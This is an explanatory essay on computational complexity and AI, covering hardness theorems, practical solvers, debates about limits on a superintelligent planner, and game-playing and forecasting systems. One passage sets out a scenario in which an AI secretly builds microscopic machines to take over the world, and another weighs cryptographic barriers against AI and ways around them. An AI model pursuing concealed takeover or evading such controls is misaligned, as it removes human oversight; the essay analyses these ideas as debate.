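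A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn well from photographs because they detect the same local features everywhere in an image.

Someone might defend the proof by pointing to human behavior that is unlearnable, such as encrypting a message with a secret random key, since no program could predict the result without the key. Guerzhoy replies that failing to predict this isn't an interesting limit on AI. People also do long calculations on paper, but the intermediate steps can make these easier to learn, as they do for parity.

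Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves open whether human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij had already stressed on social media that the theorem covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows data that no human would produce. In 2026, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article from van Rooij's group, repeated that training an AI to human level is intractable, without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

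Language models predict the next word of human text far better than chance, so they already meet the theorem's very low standard for that kind of behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may be feasible when the input length, n, is small. Their theorem, like others about growth, doesn't specify the length at which learning becomes infeasible. Because the situations people face have limited length, the theorem can't support a forecast about the next few decades.

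Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that physical processes on Earth produced beings who use language, so if producing them is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He would rather doubt that P differs from NP than accept such a coincidence. A simpler explanation is that producing these beings was never a hard instance of the problem, just as the proteins that evolution selected are not hard instances of protein folding. The argument doesn't show that learning from recorded behaviour is feasible, because evolution didn't work that way.

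Guerzhoy finds a similar gap in an older argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that thinking requires solving the *frame problem*, which is roughly working out what an event changes and what it leaves alone. The general problem is intractable, but Fodor didn't argue that people always solve it exactly.

### Fixed computation for each token

Language models produce text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that the computation a model does for each token limits which tasks it can do. For a prompt of N tokens, they estimate this computation at about N²·d operations, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. The amount doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. One small Llama model used 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they gave it, whether the prompt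 asked about renewable energy or posed an equation.

Sikka and Sikka conclude from Hartmanis and Stearns's time hierarchy theorem that a language model, or an agent built on one, will inevitably give false answers to tasks that need n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt. Their examples include multiplying matrices and listing all strings of a given length. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such tasks.

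The matrix example doesn't even exceed the limit for a single token. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain all 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d, which is larger than n³. A model may well get the product wrong, but the number of operations doesn't explain why.

For other tasks, n can be nearly as large as N, and n³ does eventually exceed N²·d. But a model repeats the computation for every token it writes, so longer answers give it more computation in total. An ordinary processor also does limited work per step, but it can run an n³ algorithm by taking more steps. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in an idealised setting, models of this type can solve every problem in P if they may write polynomially many intermediate tokens. Models that must answer at once can solve only a class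 of problems that is probably much smaller, so Sikka and Sikka's argument has some force against immediate answers.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, avoid the limit. They argue that each step still does the same fixed amount of computation and that the number of tokens allowed is far too small for many tasks. The fixed computation per step doesn't limit the total, but the number of tokens does. They cite experiments at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, and writing them all out could exceed a model's token limit. A model that can run code can print them with a program of a few lines. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model, although they intend their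 theorem to cover agents too.

Tools don't remove exponential growth, since a program that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps is infeasible even when a language model starts it. But Sikka and Sikka assume that the model must use the slowest method. In their example of checking that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest, they rule out bounds and heuristics, which leaves about 10¹⁷ routes to compare. An agent could instead run an exact solver like the one used for the Korean bars, which avoids nearly all of that work.

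A theorem that models must sometimes fail also doesn't show how often they will. Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that any language model gives false answers on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this result but argues that the probability of meeting such inputs can be made tiny. That conclusion assumes suitable training data and doesn't cover users whose questions differ from it. Kalai and Vempala have argued that false answers are inevitable in that case.

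## What separates the cases where hardness held from those where it did not

Some hard problems have proved far easier to solve in practice than others, and the table compares the main cases. Its third column lists which of the theorem's requirements people gave up, such as an exact answer, a guarantee, or a method that works on every instance and at every size.

| Case | Hardness result | What people gave up | Source of the instances | Data or feedback | What still fails |
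|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Finding the best fold of any HP chain is NP-hard | Generality, proof that the fold is best | Evolution | Solved structures, related sequences | Antibodies, disordered and fold-switching proteins |
| Chess and Go | EXPTIME-complete on n-by-n boards | Size, perfect play | An opponent | Results of self-play games | Go programs against trained adversaries |
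| Industrial formulas | SAT is NP-complete; some formulas need very long resolution proofs | Generality | Engineers | Clauses learned from conflicts | Multiplication circuits |
| Random formulas near the threshold | Almost all formulas without solutions need very long resolution proofs | Size, or proof that no solution exists | Chance | Number of false clauses | Proofs beyond a few hundred variables |
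| Ciphers | None for factoring; for some lattice problems, typical instances are as hard as the worst | Nothing | An opponent who knows the answer | Solved examples that anyone can make | Keys of the recommended sizes |
| Tours and schedules | NP-hard | Proof of optimality on the largest instances | Maps, businesses, random generators | Gap between the best solution and a bound | Job shops with similar numbers of jobs and machines |
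| Training neural networks | Fitting three nodes exactly is NP-complete | Small networks, exact fit | Mostly natural data | Error on each example | Parity functions |

The source of the instances separates the cases better than whether the solver gave something up, since giving something up doesn't guarantee success. Local search on random formulas gives up the ability to prove that no solution exists, and it still gets stuck near the satisfiability threshold. An attacker on a good cipher has nothing useful to give up, because decrypting with a nearly correct key produces gibberish.

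### Who or what supplies the instances

As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have added up the numbers from 1 to 100 almost at once, to his teacher's surprise. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, continues the story. The teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by setting him a problem he can't solve. Grouse has to show the class the answer afterwards, so he can only use problems with answers that are easy to check, which means problems in NP. His chances depend on which of five possible worlds he lives in:

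| World | What is true there | How Grouse fares |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or something close to it | Gauss solves every problem Grouse can set |
| Heuristica | NP problems have hard instances, but these are hard to find | Grouse might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to make, but not together with their answers | Grouse stumps Gauss but can't solve the problem either |
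| Minicrypt | Some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but public-key cryptography is impossible | Grouse picks an answer, computes a problem from it and stumps Gauss |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography works | Grouse and a favourite pupil agree on such a problem by talking openly in front of Gauss |

Nobody has ruled out any of these worlds. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to the real one because, as far as anyone knew, RSA was secure. But all five descriptions concern what Grouse could do if he set out to stump someone. Even in Cryptomania, most problems come from sources that aren't trying to stump anyone, so secure ciphers and easy industrial formulas can coexist.

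Evolution discarded sequences that didn't fold reliably, which is the reverse of what Grouse wants. Engineers have a weaker bias in the same direction as evolution. Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that the repetition and small backdoors in industrial formulas may come from the way people design complex systems. They add that if all the software people verify has so much structure, people are probably missing a wide range of more efficient and more secure designs. On this view, solvers do well partly because engineers build systems they can understand.

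Instances can also become hard without an opponent. In Heuristica, the time needed to solve a problem may depend on how long it took to produce. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as producing it, and each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes time T to produce, solving it takes 2T. The second has then taken 3T to produce and needs another 6T to solve. The total time triples with each problem and reaches about 59,000T after ten.

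Impagliazzo gives the example of designing the smallest circuit for a task. A method that checks most circuits quickly may still fail on the smallest ones, which are the ones engineers want. People have heavily optimised multiplication circuits, which may help explain why formulas that compare them are so hard, although nobody has shown that it does.

Random instances can be as hard as those an opponent chooses. Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved in 1990 that, roughly, if anyone can quickly generate hard instances of some NP problem, then some NP problems are hard on instances picked uniformly at random. The result applies only to certain problems. Random maps of 100 cities are easy for exact solvers, and so are random formulas well below the satisfiability threshold.

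The two kinds of opponent in the table differ in how easily they can make hard instances. A cryptographer can make one with very little work by starting from the answer, for example by multiplying two secret primes, but a Go player can't do this. To steer the game into a position that the other side will misjudge, the player has to understand that position better than the other side does, while the other side makes half the moves. Human opponents of a Go program are therefore more like Grouse in Heuristica, who has to work hard to find each difficult problem.

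### Confining the exponential

Parameterised complexity gives one formal account of how structure can make an NP-hard problem manageable. It measures running time in terms of the input size, n, and a second number, k, that describes some feature of the instance. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if an algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where c is a constant and f may grow exponentially or faster. The exponential part depends only on k, so large instances are easy if k is small.

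Suppose a museum has 1,000 rooms joined by corridors, and the director wants to put guards in ten rooms so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten rooms. But any unguarded corridor needs a guard at one of its ends, so a program can pick such a corridor, try each end in turn, and repeat. After placing ten guards, it has tried at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, but with k guards this method takes about 2ᵏ steps, multiplied by a small power of the museum's size.

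A small k doesn't always help. If the director instead wants ten rooms with no corridor between any two of them, nobody knows a method that keeps k out of the exponent of n, and most specialists think there is none.

For logical formulas, k could be the size of a backdoor. A *strong* backdoor is a set of variables such that unit propagation settles the formula whatever values those variables take. A solver that knew a strong backdoor of 20 variables would need only about a million runs of unit propagation. Hemaspaandra and Williams cite a proof by Yannet Interian that even the smallest backdoors of random 3-SAT formulas almost always grow in proportion to the number of variables, so trying every assignment to them would still take exponential time.

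The measured values for industrial formulas are lower than for random ones, but still large. Zulkoski and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the size of a backdoor that allows for clause learning and restarts. These averaged 35% of the variables for industrial formulas and 64% for random ones. Their upper bounds on treewidth averaged 32% of the number of variables for industrial formulas and 82% for random ones. Values that large would restrict a solver's search very little, though the true values may be much lower, since the programs that calculate the bounds are heuristics.

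Backdoors also fit some kinds of search better than others. SAT solvers often find solutions after setting few variables, but Hemaspaandra and Williams note that, according to conventional wisdom, branch-and-bound solvers for integer programs find most solutions only deep in the search. Research in parameterised complexity has identified kinds of structure that are enough to make an instance easy, but it hasn't yet identified the structure that does so in most industrial problems.

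### Training data as stored answers

The other account concerns information that comes with the problem. In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton studied programs that receive extra text, called *advice*. The advice can depend only on the input's length, its own length must be polynomial in the input's length, and the time spent producing it doesn't count. *Power of data in quantum machine learning* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2020) treats training examples as a restricted form of advice.

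They show that a single example can be enough to make an impossible problem easy. In one version of their argument, each length n has a secret bit that no program can compute. If the bit is 1, the answer is "yes" for strings of length n with an odd number of 1s. If the bit is 0, the answer is "yes" for those with an even number. No program can answer these questions unaided. But if a program is told that the answer for 0111 is "yes", it can infer that the secret bit for length 4 is 1, because 0111 has three 1s, and then answer correctly for every string of length 4.

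Nobody can collect examples of something uncomputable, so Huang and colleagues take their examples from quantum physics. Suppose an experimenter describes the starting state of a quantum system with p numbers, lets the system evolve and records the average value of a measurement. Predicting this value from a description of the system is hard for ordinary computers if quantum computers are more powerful. However, the value is always a quadratic function of the p numbers, with p² coefficients. The physical process does the hard computation, so an ordinary learning program only has to fit this function to the results. Ignoring a constant, it needs about p²/ε² examples, where ε is the allowed average error. With ten numbers and an error of 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, however large the quantum system is.

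AlphaFold's training data are similar. Each solved structure records the result of a physical process that nobody had to simulate, and the related sequences record which mutations survived billions of years of selection. AlphaZero's data, by contrast, come from its own games and contain no answers from outside. But the program has to play those 44 million games only once, and it can use the results in every later game.

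Karp and Lipton showed that advice of polynomial length, including data, can't make every instance of an NP-hard problem easy unless the *polynomial hierarchy* collapses. This hierarchy is a ladder of complexity classes built on top of NP, and most specialists believe its levels are all different. Pérez-Guijarro (2024) proves in *On classical advice, sampling advise and complexity assumptions for learning separations* that examples drawn from any fixed distribution are strictly weaker than advice in general. If the distribution can be chosen freely, examples are as powerful as advice, even without answers, because a helper can encode the advice in how often each question appears. AlphaFold's alignments are loosely similar, since the related sequences are unlabeled and the useful information lies in which sequences exist.

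Data also don't help if the solver could have produced them. Tomašev, McClean and Bausch (2026) note in *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* that factoring is still believed to be hard for ordinary computers even with training data. An attacker can already make any number of solved examples by multiplying primes, so being given more adds nothing. The property that lets Grouse set a hard problem with a known answer therefore also makes a collection of such problems useless to Gauss.

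### When a hardness theorem is a good forecast

These comparisons suggest that a hardness theorem is a good guide to practical difficulty if the instances come from a source known to produce hard ones, the user needs what the theorem rules out, and nobody has a collection of relevant answers that the solver couldn't have computed. If any of these conditions fails, the theorem should have little effect on a forecast.

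One can check the conditions before anyone has tried to solve the problem, so the rule makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that solvers of any kind will keep failing to prove that random 3-SAT formulas near the threshold with many thousands of variables have no solution. A program that produced such proofs for formulas with 100,000 variables would be strong evidence against the rule. The rule also predicts that formulas written to defeat a solver will be much harder than formulas of the same size from circuit design. The "crafted" formulas in competitions are often small and very hard, which broadly fits this prediction.

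The rule gives no reason to expect machines to fail at Go, even though an opponent supplies the positions and perfect play is provably intractable on large boards. A Go program doesn't need perfect play, and its opponents can't easily make positions that are hard for it. The later defeats of KataGo fit the rule less well, since they showed that an opponent can sometimes find weaknesses easily after all, although weaknesses of that kind don't follow from Go's EXPTIME-completeness.

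The pigeonhole formulas pose a different problem for the rule, because they come from ordinary engineering and still defeat plain CDCL. Predicting that failure requires Haken's theorem instead of NP-hardness, and the prediction holds only until someone adds a different kind of reasoning, as Satsuma does.

We can't use the rule to tell which problems are easy. Nobody has proved that typical instances from Taillard's job-shop generator are hard, but some of its instances are still open after decades. The multiplication circuits are also hard, although nobody designed them to be. In such cases the only useful evidence is how solvers perform on instances from the same source.

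### Problems that rarely appear in such comparisons

Chess, Go and protein folding are famous partly because machines succeeded at them. Problems on which nobody made progress get much less attention, so a list of well-known cases overstates how often people get around hardness.

String theory, a proposed theory of all physical forces, allows a huge number of *vacua*, stable states of the universe with different physical laws. The energy density of empty space in the real universe is about 10⁻¹²⁰ in the theory's natural units, so we would expect a vacuum to match it by chance only if there were at least about 10¹²⁰ of them. In a simplified model, finding a match means choosing whole numbers so that a sum lands in a tiny interval, much as in the knapsack problem. Denef and Douglas prove that this is NP-complete, and they warn that physicists might never identify the right vacuum even with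 compelling evidence that it exists. An approximate answer doesn't help here, and there is only one universe to learn from. Nobody has found a vacuum that matches all the observed data.

Selection also affects the evidence within a single field. Zulkoski and colleagues used random formulas as a baseline, but included only those their solver could finish in under five minutes, because the random formulas in recent competitions were too hard for it. Companies have little reason to publish the scheduling problems they gave up on, and an engineer whose circuit is too hard to verify may split it into smaller parts. With those hard instances missing, practical problems look easier than they were.

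The rule above comes from the same well-known cases, so agreement with them is weak evidence for it. A fairer test would use a list of problems that were not chosen for having been solved in practice. Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 book on NP-completeness lists more than 300 problems. Someone could draw 30 of them at random, apply the rule to each, and then ask the people who face these problems how large an instance they can solve.

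## The argument that hardness limits a superintelligent planner

The hardness theorems apply to every computer, so several writers have argued that even a *superintelligence*, an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task, will run into problems that no amount of intelligence can solve. The theorems do rule out some abilities, but a planner doesn't need perfect answers to outdo people. Most of the dispute is about whether the theorems also limit how far it can surpass people.

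### Naam, Myhrvold and Adams

The novelist Ramez Naam made this argument around the start of 2014 in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He was answering Vernor Vinge, who had predicted in 1993 that the first machine smarter than people would design a still smarter one in less time, and that this would repeat at a growing pace. Naam replies that most interesting problems get much harder as they get bigger, and his examples include protein folding and chemistry. The equation that governs electrons is too hard to solve exactly for more than a few of them, and even the fastest approximations take time that grows as the square of the system's size.

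Naam then supposes that designing intelligence is also an N² problem. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it does twice the work in the same time, but that improves the design only by a factor of √2, or about 40%. The next gain is about 19%, then 9%, and all the gains together never more than double the AI's intelligence.

This ceiling exists only because every generation gets the same amount of time. Suppose instead that reaching level I takes I² units of work in total, and that an AI at level I does I units a month and improves continuously. Going from level 2 to level 4 takes 12 units and four months. Going from 4 to 8 takes 48 units and eight months. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the AI keeps improving without a ceiling, but its growth does not run away.

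The model also needs an exponent, which nobody can measure because there is no unit of intelligence. Hertling (2014), in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, compares the question to estimating the number of alien civilisations, because the answer depends on several quantities that nobody knows precisely. Theorems about routes or logical formulas don't provide these numbers.

Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, applied the argument to jobs. Myhrvold (2018), in *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, notes that NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it had human "computers" doing calculations by hand in the 1960s. Since some problems will always be hard for computers, he foresees no end to people's work finding better ways to program them. But the fact that a problem is hard for every computer doesn't give people an advantage in solving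 it, and AI systems have begun to win contests in writing heuristics. In the same lecture, Myhrvold says he expects machines to be smarter than people one day, and GeekWire reports that in 2025 he thought this needed at least one more "miracle".

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory, makes the broadest version of the argument in an April 2026 essay for Pebblebed. He argues that "intelligence" has no technical definition, whereas hardness theorems cover every possible program on any computer we know how to design. He expects natural hard problems to constrain an AI as they constrain people, and he proposes building obstacles for AI out of hard problems, as cryptographers do against attackers. He admits that he has not worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

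Hard problems can protect particular things. If a valve opens only on a command with a valid digital signature, an AI without the key can't forge one, however intelligent it is. But it could find a way around the signature, as most attackers do with ciphers, and no theorem can show that a designer has blocked every such route. The protection also depends on which problem is used. Adams lists the knapsack problem as an example of a hard problem, but the cipher that Merkle and Hellman based on it in 1978 was broken in 1982.

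### From hard problems to small consequences

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote *Complexity no Bar to AI* partly in reply to Naam. He filled in the steps that lead from hard problems to the conclusion that AI will change little. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes.
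3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent has only small long-term effects.
7. If each AI has only small effects, so do all of them together.
8. So AI as a whole has only small long-term effects.

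Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises, but he considers each of the first five questionable or false.

The first two premises treat every task as a worst case, but many real tasks are far easier, including folding natural proteins and solving most industrial formulas. Gwern gives an example from automated planning that Jussi Rintanen described in 2012. A satellite planning problem from a standard test set became a formula with almost 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. Rintanen's program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time to write the formula, and did not have to undo a single guess.

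A planner can also change the task. Warehouse operators can put barcode tags on the floor, so their robots don't need to find their way as well as people do. Some tasks can't be changed this way. An attacker who wants to decrypt a particular message without the key, and can't get at the computers that hold it, has to solve a problem that is hard on nearly every instance.

### How much further a better planner gets

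The third premise is correct about faster hardware, since a millionfold speed-up lets an exhaustive search handle only about 20 more variables. At a billion trials a second, exhaustive search can settle 3-SAT formulas of about 55 variables in a year, while PPSZ could settle formulas of about 140 in the same time, ignoring the work within each run. A better method can therefore help far more than a millionfold speed-up, and one would expect a more intelligent planner to find better methods.

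Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that if P differs from NP, that limits human brains as much as computers, so it gives neither side an advantage. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us. Aaronson later wrote on his blog that he had become more open to worries about AI risk because deep learning had unexpectedly succeeded on many problems, including Go without any human games to learn from.

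The fourth premise, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly more benefit, is sometimes true. A superintelligence could hardly improve on the best known world tour, which is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, and even a perfect player might seldom beat the best chess programs from the normal starting position. But harder problems often leave more room for a better planner. In the standard job-shop problem with 1,000 jobs and 1,000 machines, the shortest possible schedule could, as far as anyone has proved, be up to 37% shorter than the best known one.

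Small gains can also be valuable. Gwern mentions shipping companies, whose profits are only a few percent of their revenue. If a company spends 97 of every 100 dollars it takes in, cutting its costs by 1.5% raises its profit by almost half, at least until its competitors do the same.

### Small advantages over many contests

The fifth premise leaves out the way advantages accumulate. Gwern illustrates this with chess ratings on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point:

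E = 1 / (1 + 10^((weaker rating − stronger rating)/400))

In 2016 the chess program Komodo had an Elo rating of 3358, and the highest rating that world champion Magnus Carlsen had reached was 2882. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94 per game. If Komodo won 94% of its games and lost the rest, it would lose about one in 500 five-game matches. Draws would make an upset even less likely. The 476-point difference is rough, though, because computers earn their ratings mostly against other computers, and people mostly against other people.

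The same calculation works for smaller advantages. The table gives the stronger player's chance of winning most of the games, assuming the games are independent and there are no draws.

| Chance of winning one game | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 94% | 99.8% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A slight advantage therefore becomes a near-certainty of coming out ahead if the same rivals compete often enough, as companies or investors do, but it counts for much less in a single contest. Small failure rates also compound. A plan with 20 steps that each work 94% of the time succeeds only 29% of the time if every step has to work on the first try. A planner that can notice a failed step and try again avoids most of this loss.

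The seventh premise, about all AIs together, doesn't account for how easily people can copy software. Gwern points out that a world-class Go player takes at least 15 years to train, while anyone with the files can copy a Go program to another computer. Copies help little with one exponentially hard instance, but a thousand of them can work on a thousand separate problems at once, and much of the world's work consists of separate problems.

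### Problems that stay hard in practice

A Reddit user who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, objected to Gwern's essay. He accepted the usual caveats about worst cases and constant factors, but argued that many problems are hard both in theory and in practice. One example he gave was working out who wins a game of Go, and by how much, from a random starting position. He thought even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy might not finish this calculation before the end of the universe.

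His other main example was chaotic systems, such as the weather, in which small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. This limit comes from missing information, so it would remain even if P equalled NP and the planner had unlimited computing power. But a planner could still beat its rivals, because forecasting storms 20 days further ahead than anyone else would give it a large advantage in farming, shipping or war.

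Gwern answered with an idea usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we can predict stable processes and control unstable ones. In response, lazygraduatestudent pointed out that Go is hard to solve without being unstable, so there is nothing to control. Gwern replied that random Go positions don't come up naturally. But lazygraduatestudent also listed hard problems that do, such as scheduling an airline's flights, proving theorems and finding bugs in software. Another commenter observed that an airline doesn't need the best possible schedule. By the end, lazygraduatestudent agreed that an AI would be better than people at all of these tasks and maintained only that its solutions would be far from optimal.

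A computational physicist gave a more detailed example on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. The *band gap* of a material affects the colour of an LED and the energy a solar cell can absorb. Physicists estimate it with several approximate methods. In the physicist's illustration, one method takes time proportional to N³ for N electrons, and a more accurate one takes time proportional to N⁴:

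| Electrons | Faster method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

Both methods run in polynomial time, yet the larger calculations are infeasible. The faster method is often wrong by a factor of two, and the more accurate one is still 8% off for diamond. The physicist argued that nobody can assume a superintelligence would find a fast method accurate to within 1%, since none may exist. That is true, but AlphaFold shows that the physical calculation isn't always necessary. Given enough measurements of similar materials, a program might learn to predict the band gap.

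The physicist then applied this to a scenario in which an AI secretly designs microscopic machines and uses them to take over the world. Such a plan needs several difficult predictions to be right almost at once, and the physicist thought there was a more than 99% chance that at least one of them is infeasible. In that case, the AI would have to run experiments, which take time, produce mistakes and might reveal the plan. The physicist didn't conclude that a takeover is impossible.

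*10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong post, argues against this kind of reasoning on the grounds that complexity results concern general methods for all instances, so they don't show that a particular step is infeasible. The author accepts that some technologies may need trial and error even for a superintelligence, but expects it to need far fewer attempts than people would. The physicist's conclusion depends on how many experiments such a plan would need and how visible they would be. Neither writer has an estimate, and complexity theory doesn't provide one.

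### Whether a complexity class is evidence at all

Another LessWrong author drew a stronger conclusion from Gwern's essay, that knowing a problem's complexity class gives almost no evidence about whether an AI could solve it. A commenter replied that knowing a list of n items can be sorted in about n log n steps is good evidence that sorting is easy, and that the lack of a known polynomial-time method for simulating quantum systems on ordinary computers is good evidence that simulating them is hard. The author then withdrew the strong claim and defended a weaker one.

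The commenter was right, although a fast method with a guarantee supports a much more confident forecast than a proof of NP-hardness does. The linear-time method for 2-SAT, for example, works on every instance, while NP-hardness concerns only a problem's hardest instances.

A third LessWrong author pointed out that planning a holiday, seating wedding guests and packing a suitcase are versions of NP-hard problems. Commenters replied that nobody packs a suitcase optimally, and that a language model can hand a difficult packing problem to a specialised solver. The author largely agreed and concluded that complexity sets a "soft limit" in some circumstances.

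### What the hardness argument still supports

Hardness theorems limit how exact and how certain a superintelligence's plans can be. Unless P equals NP, it can't have a fast method that finds the best schedule for every factory. Even when it has found the best plan, it may be unable to prove that a rival couldn't find a better one. It should therefore expect to make mistakes, and it may sometimes do better to run an experiment or wait for more information than to keep calculating.

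These hardness results do not limit a superintelligent planner's lead over people, who are bound by the same theorems and have slower brains and, in a growing number of fields, worse heuristics. Naam's narrower claim that self-improvement would be gradual may still be correct, but supporting it would require measuring how quickly AI research gets harder.

Hardness can limit a stronger rival's advantage when the weaker side chooses the problem. In his exchange with Gwern, lazygraduatestudent imagined two people whose computers run only a text editor and an encryption program, joined by a wire. If the encryption is sound, a superintelligence can't read their messages without getting physical access to one of the machines. He contrasted this with chimpanzees, who can't design a code that humans can't break. Gwern answered, correctly, that real systems seldom meet these conditions. But people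 who did meet them could keep a few things, such as the contents of a message, secret from a much more capable planner.

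## From well-specified problems to planning in the open world

Most of the evidence that machines can plan better than people comes from problems that people had already stated precisely. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos calls games "a very, very unusual thing" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2021). In chess and Go, both players can always see the whole board. Chess, tour-finding and circuit checking also have fixed rules and a measurable goal. A program can test an answer with little computation and try as many times as needed. A company trying to win a market has few of these advantages.

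### A price cut that backfires

Suppose two shops on a street sell bags of coffee that cost them $4 each. Each shop's daily sales are 100, minus ten times its own price, plus five times the other shop's price. Both charge $12, so each sells 40 bags and makes a profit of $320 a day. A program that treats the rival's price as fixed will recommend $10, which raises sales to 60 bags and profit to $360. That is the right answer to the stated problem, but it cuts the rival's profit to $240, and the rival's best reply is to charge $9.50. The first shop then makes $285, less than before it cut its price.

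A better program would include the rival's reply, but it would need a list of the possible replies. The rival could also open a café, start a subscription or take over the first shop's lease. A chess program has a complete list of legal moves to search, but nobody has a complete list of what a rival shop might do.

The goal is unclear too. "Winning the market" could mean the largest share of sales or the highest profit, and a program that maximised its share would sell coffee at a loss.

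Quick testing fails because the sales formula is only an estimate. AlphaZero practised under the real rules of chess, but the shop can only simulate customers by assuming how they behave. A program that practises in the simulation may learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

The shop can't make many attempts either. If sales typically vary by 15 bags from day to day, and a new price would change average sales by three bags a day, a standard statistical test needs about 390 days at each price to detect the difference reliably. Comparing two prices would take more than two years, and the rival will probably change what it does in that time.

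### Hidden cards and hidden armies

Poker has the advantages of chess for a planner, except that players can't see each other's cards. Suppose the pot holds $100 and a player bets another $100 on the last round. If she bluffs too often, her opponent should always call, and if she bluffs too rarely, he should always fold. If she makes one bluff for every two bets with a strong hand, calling and folding work equally well for him. Poker programs find such mixtures of bluffs and strong bets by playing against themselves. After each hand, they calculate how much better the alternatives would have done and choose the better ones more often in future. With two players, the program's average strategy approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

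In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands of poker against four top professionals, one opponent at a time. It won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two forced opening bets). The theoretical guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, but in 2019 their program Pluribus still beat professionals at six-player tables, by about five big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. Its main training run cost less than $150 at cloud-computing prices.

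StarCraft II is a war game in which players move in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind's AlphaStar started by imitating recorded human games, then trained for 44 days in a league of programs. Some members of the league trained only to find weaknesses in the others, because a program that plays only against itself can forget how to beat older strategies. In 2019 AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of the human players on the official ladder, though this doesn't show that it was better than the best professionals. StarCraft II still has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaStar could practice it almost without limit.

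### Negotiating in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private between turns and then all move at once. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. Practicing against copies of itself prepares a program poorly for this game, because the program can develop habits that human allies don't share.

Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, therefore learned from human games, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages. Before each turn, it predicted what every player would do, given the conversation so far. It then chose a move that would do well if those predictions held, without straying too far from human play. A language model wrote messages consistent with the planned moves. In 40 online games with 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

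Cicero's opponents were not the world's best, and turns lasted only five minutes. In 2024 Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but struggled with deception and persuasion. So it won a negotiating game mostly through tactics, the part most like chess.

### Forecasting world events

Forecasting real events has no fixed rules, since anything in the world can matter. But someone else writes the question, it has a definite answer, and the forecast seldom changes the outcome. An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that has it search for news, split the question into parts and combine several estimates.

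The forecasting platform Metaculus compares such bots with ten professional forecasters, called Pros. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about the next few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The Pros answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It then compared the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

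For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened, divided by the Pros' probability. If the Pros gave 80% to an event that happened and the bots gave 65%, the bots score about −21. A score of zero means that both did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average for each season:

| Season | Bot team's score | Pros significantly ahead? |
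|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
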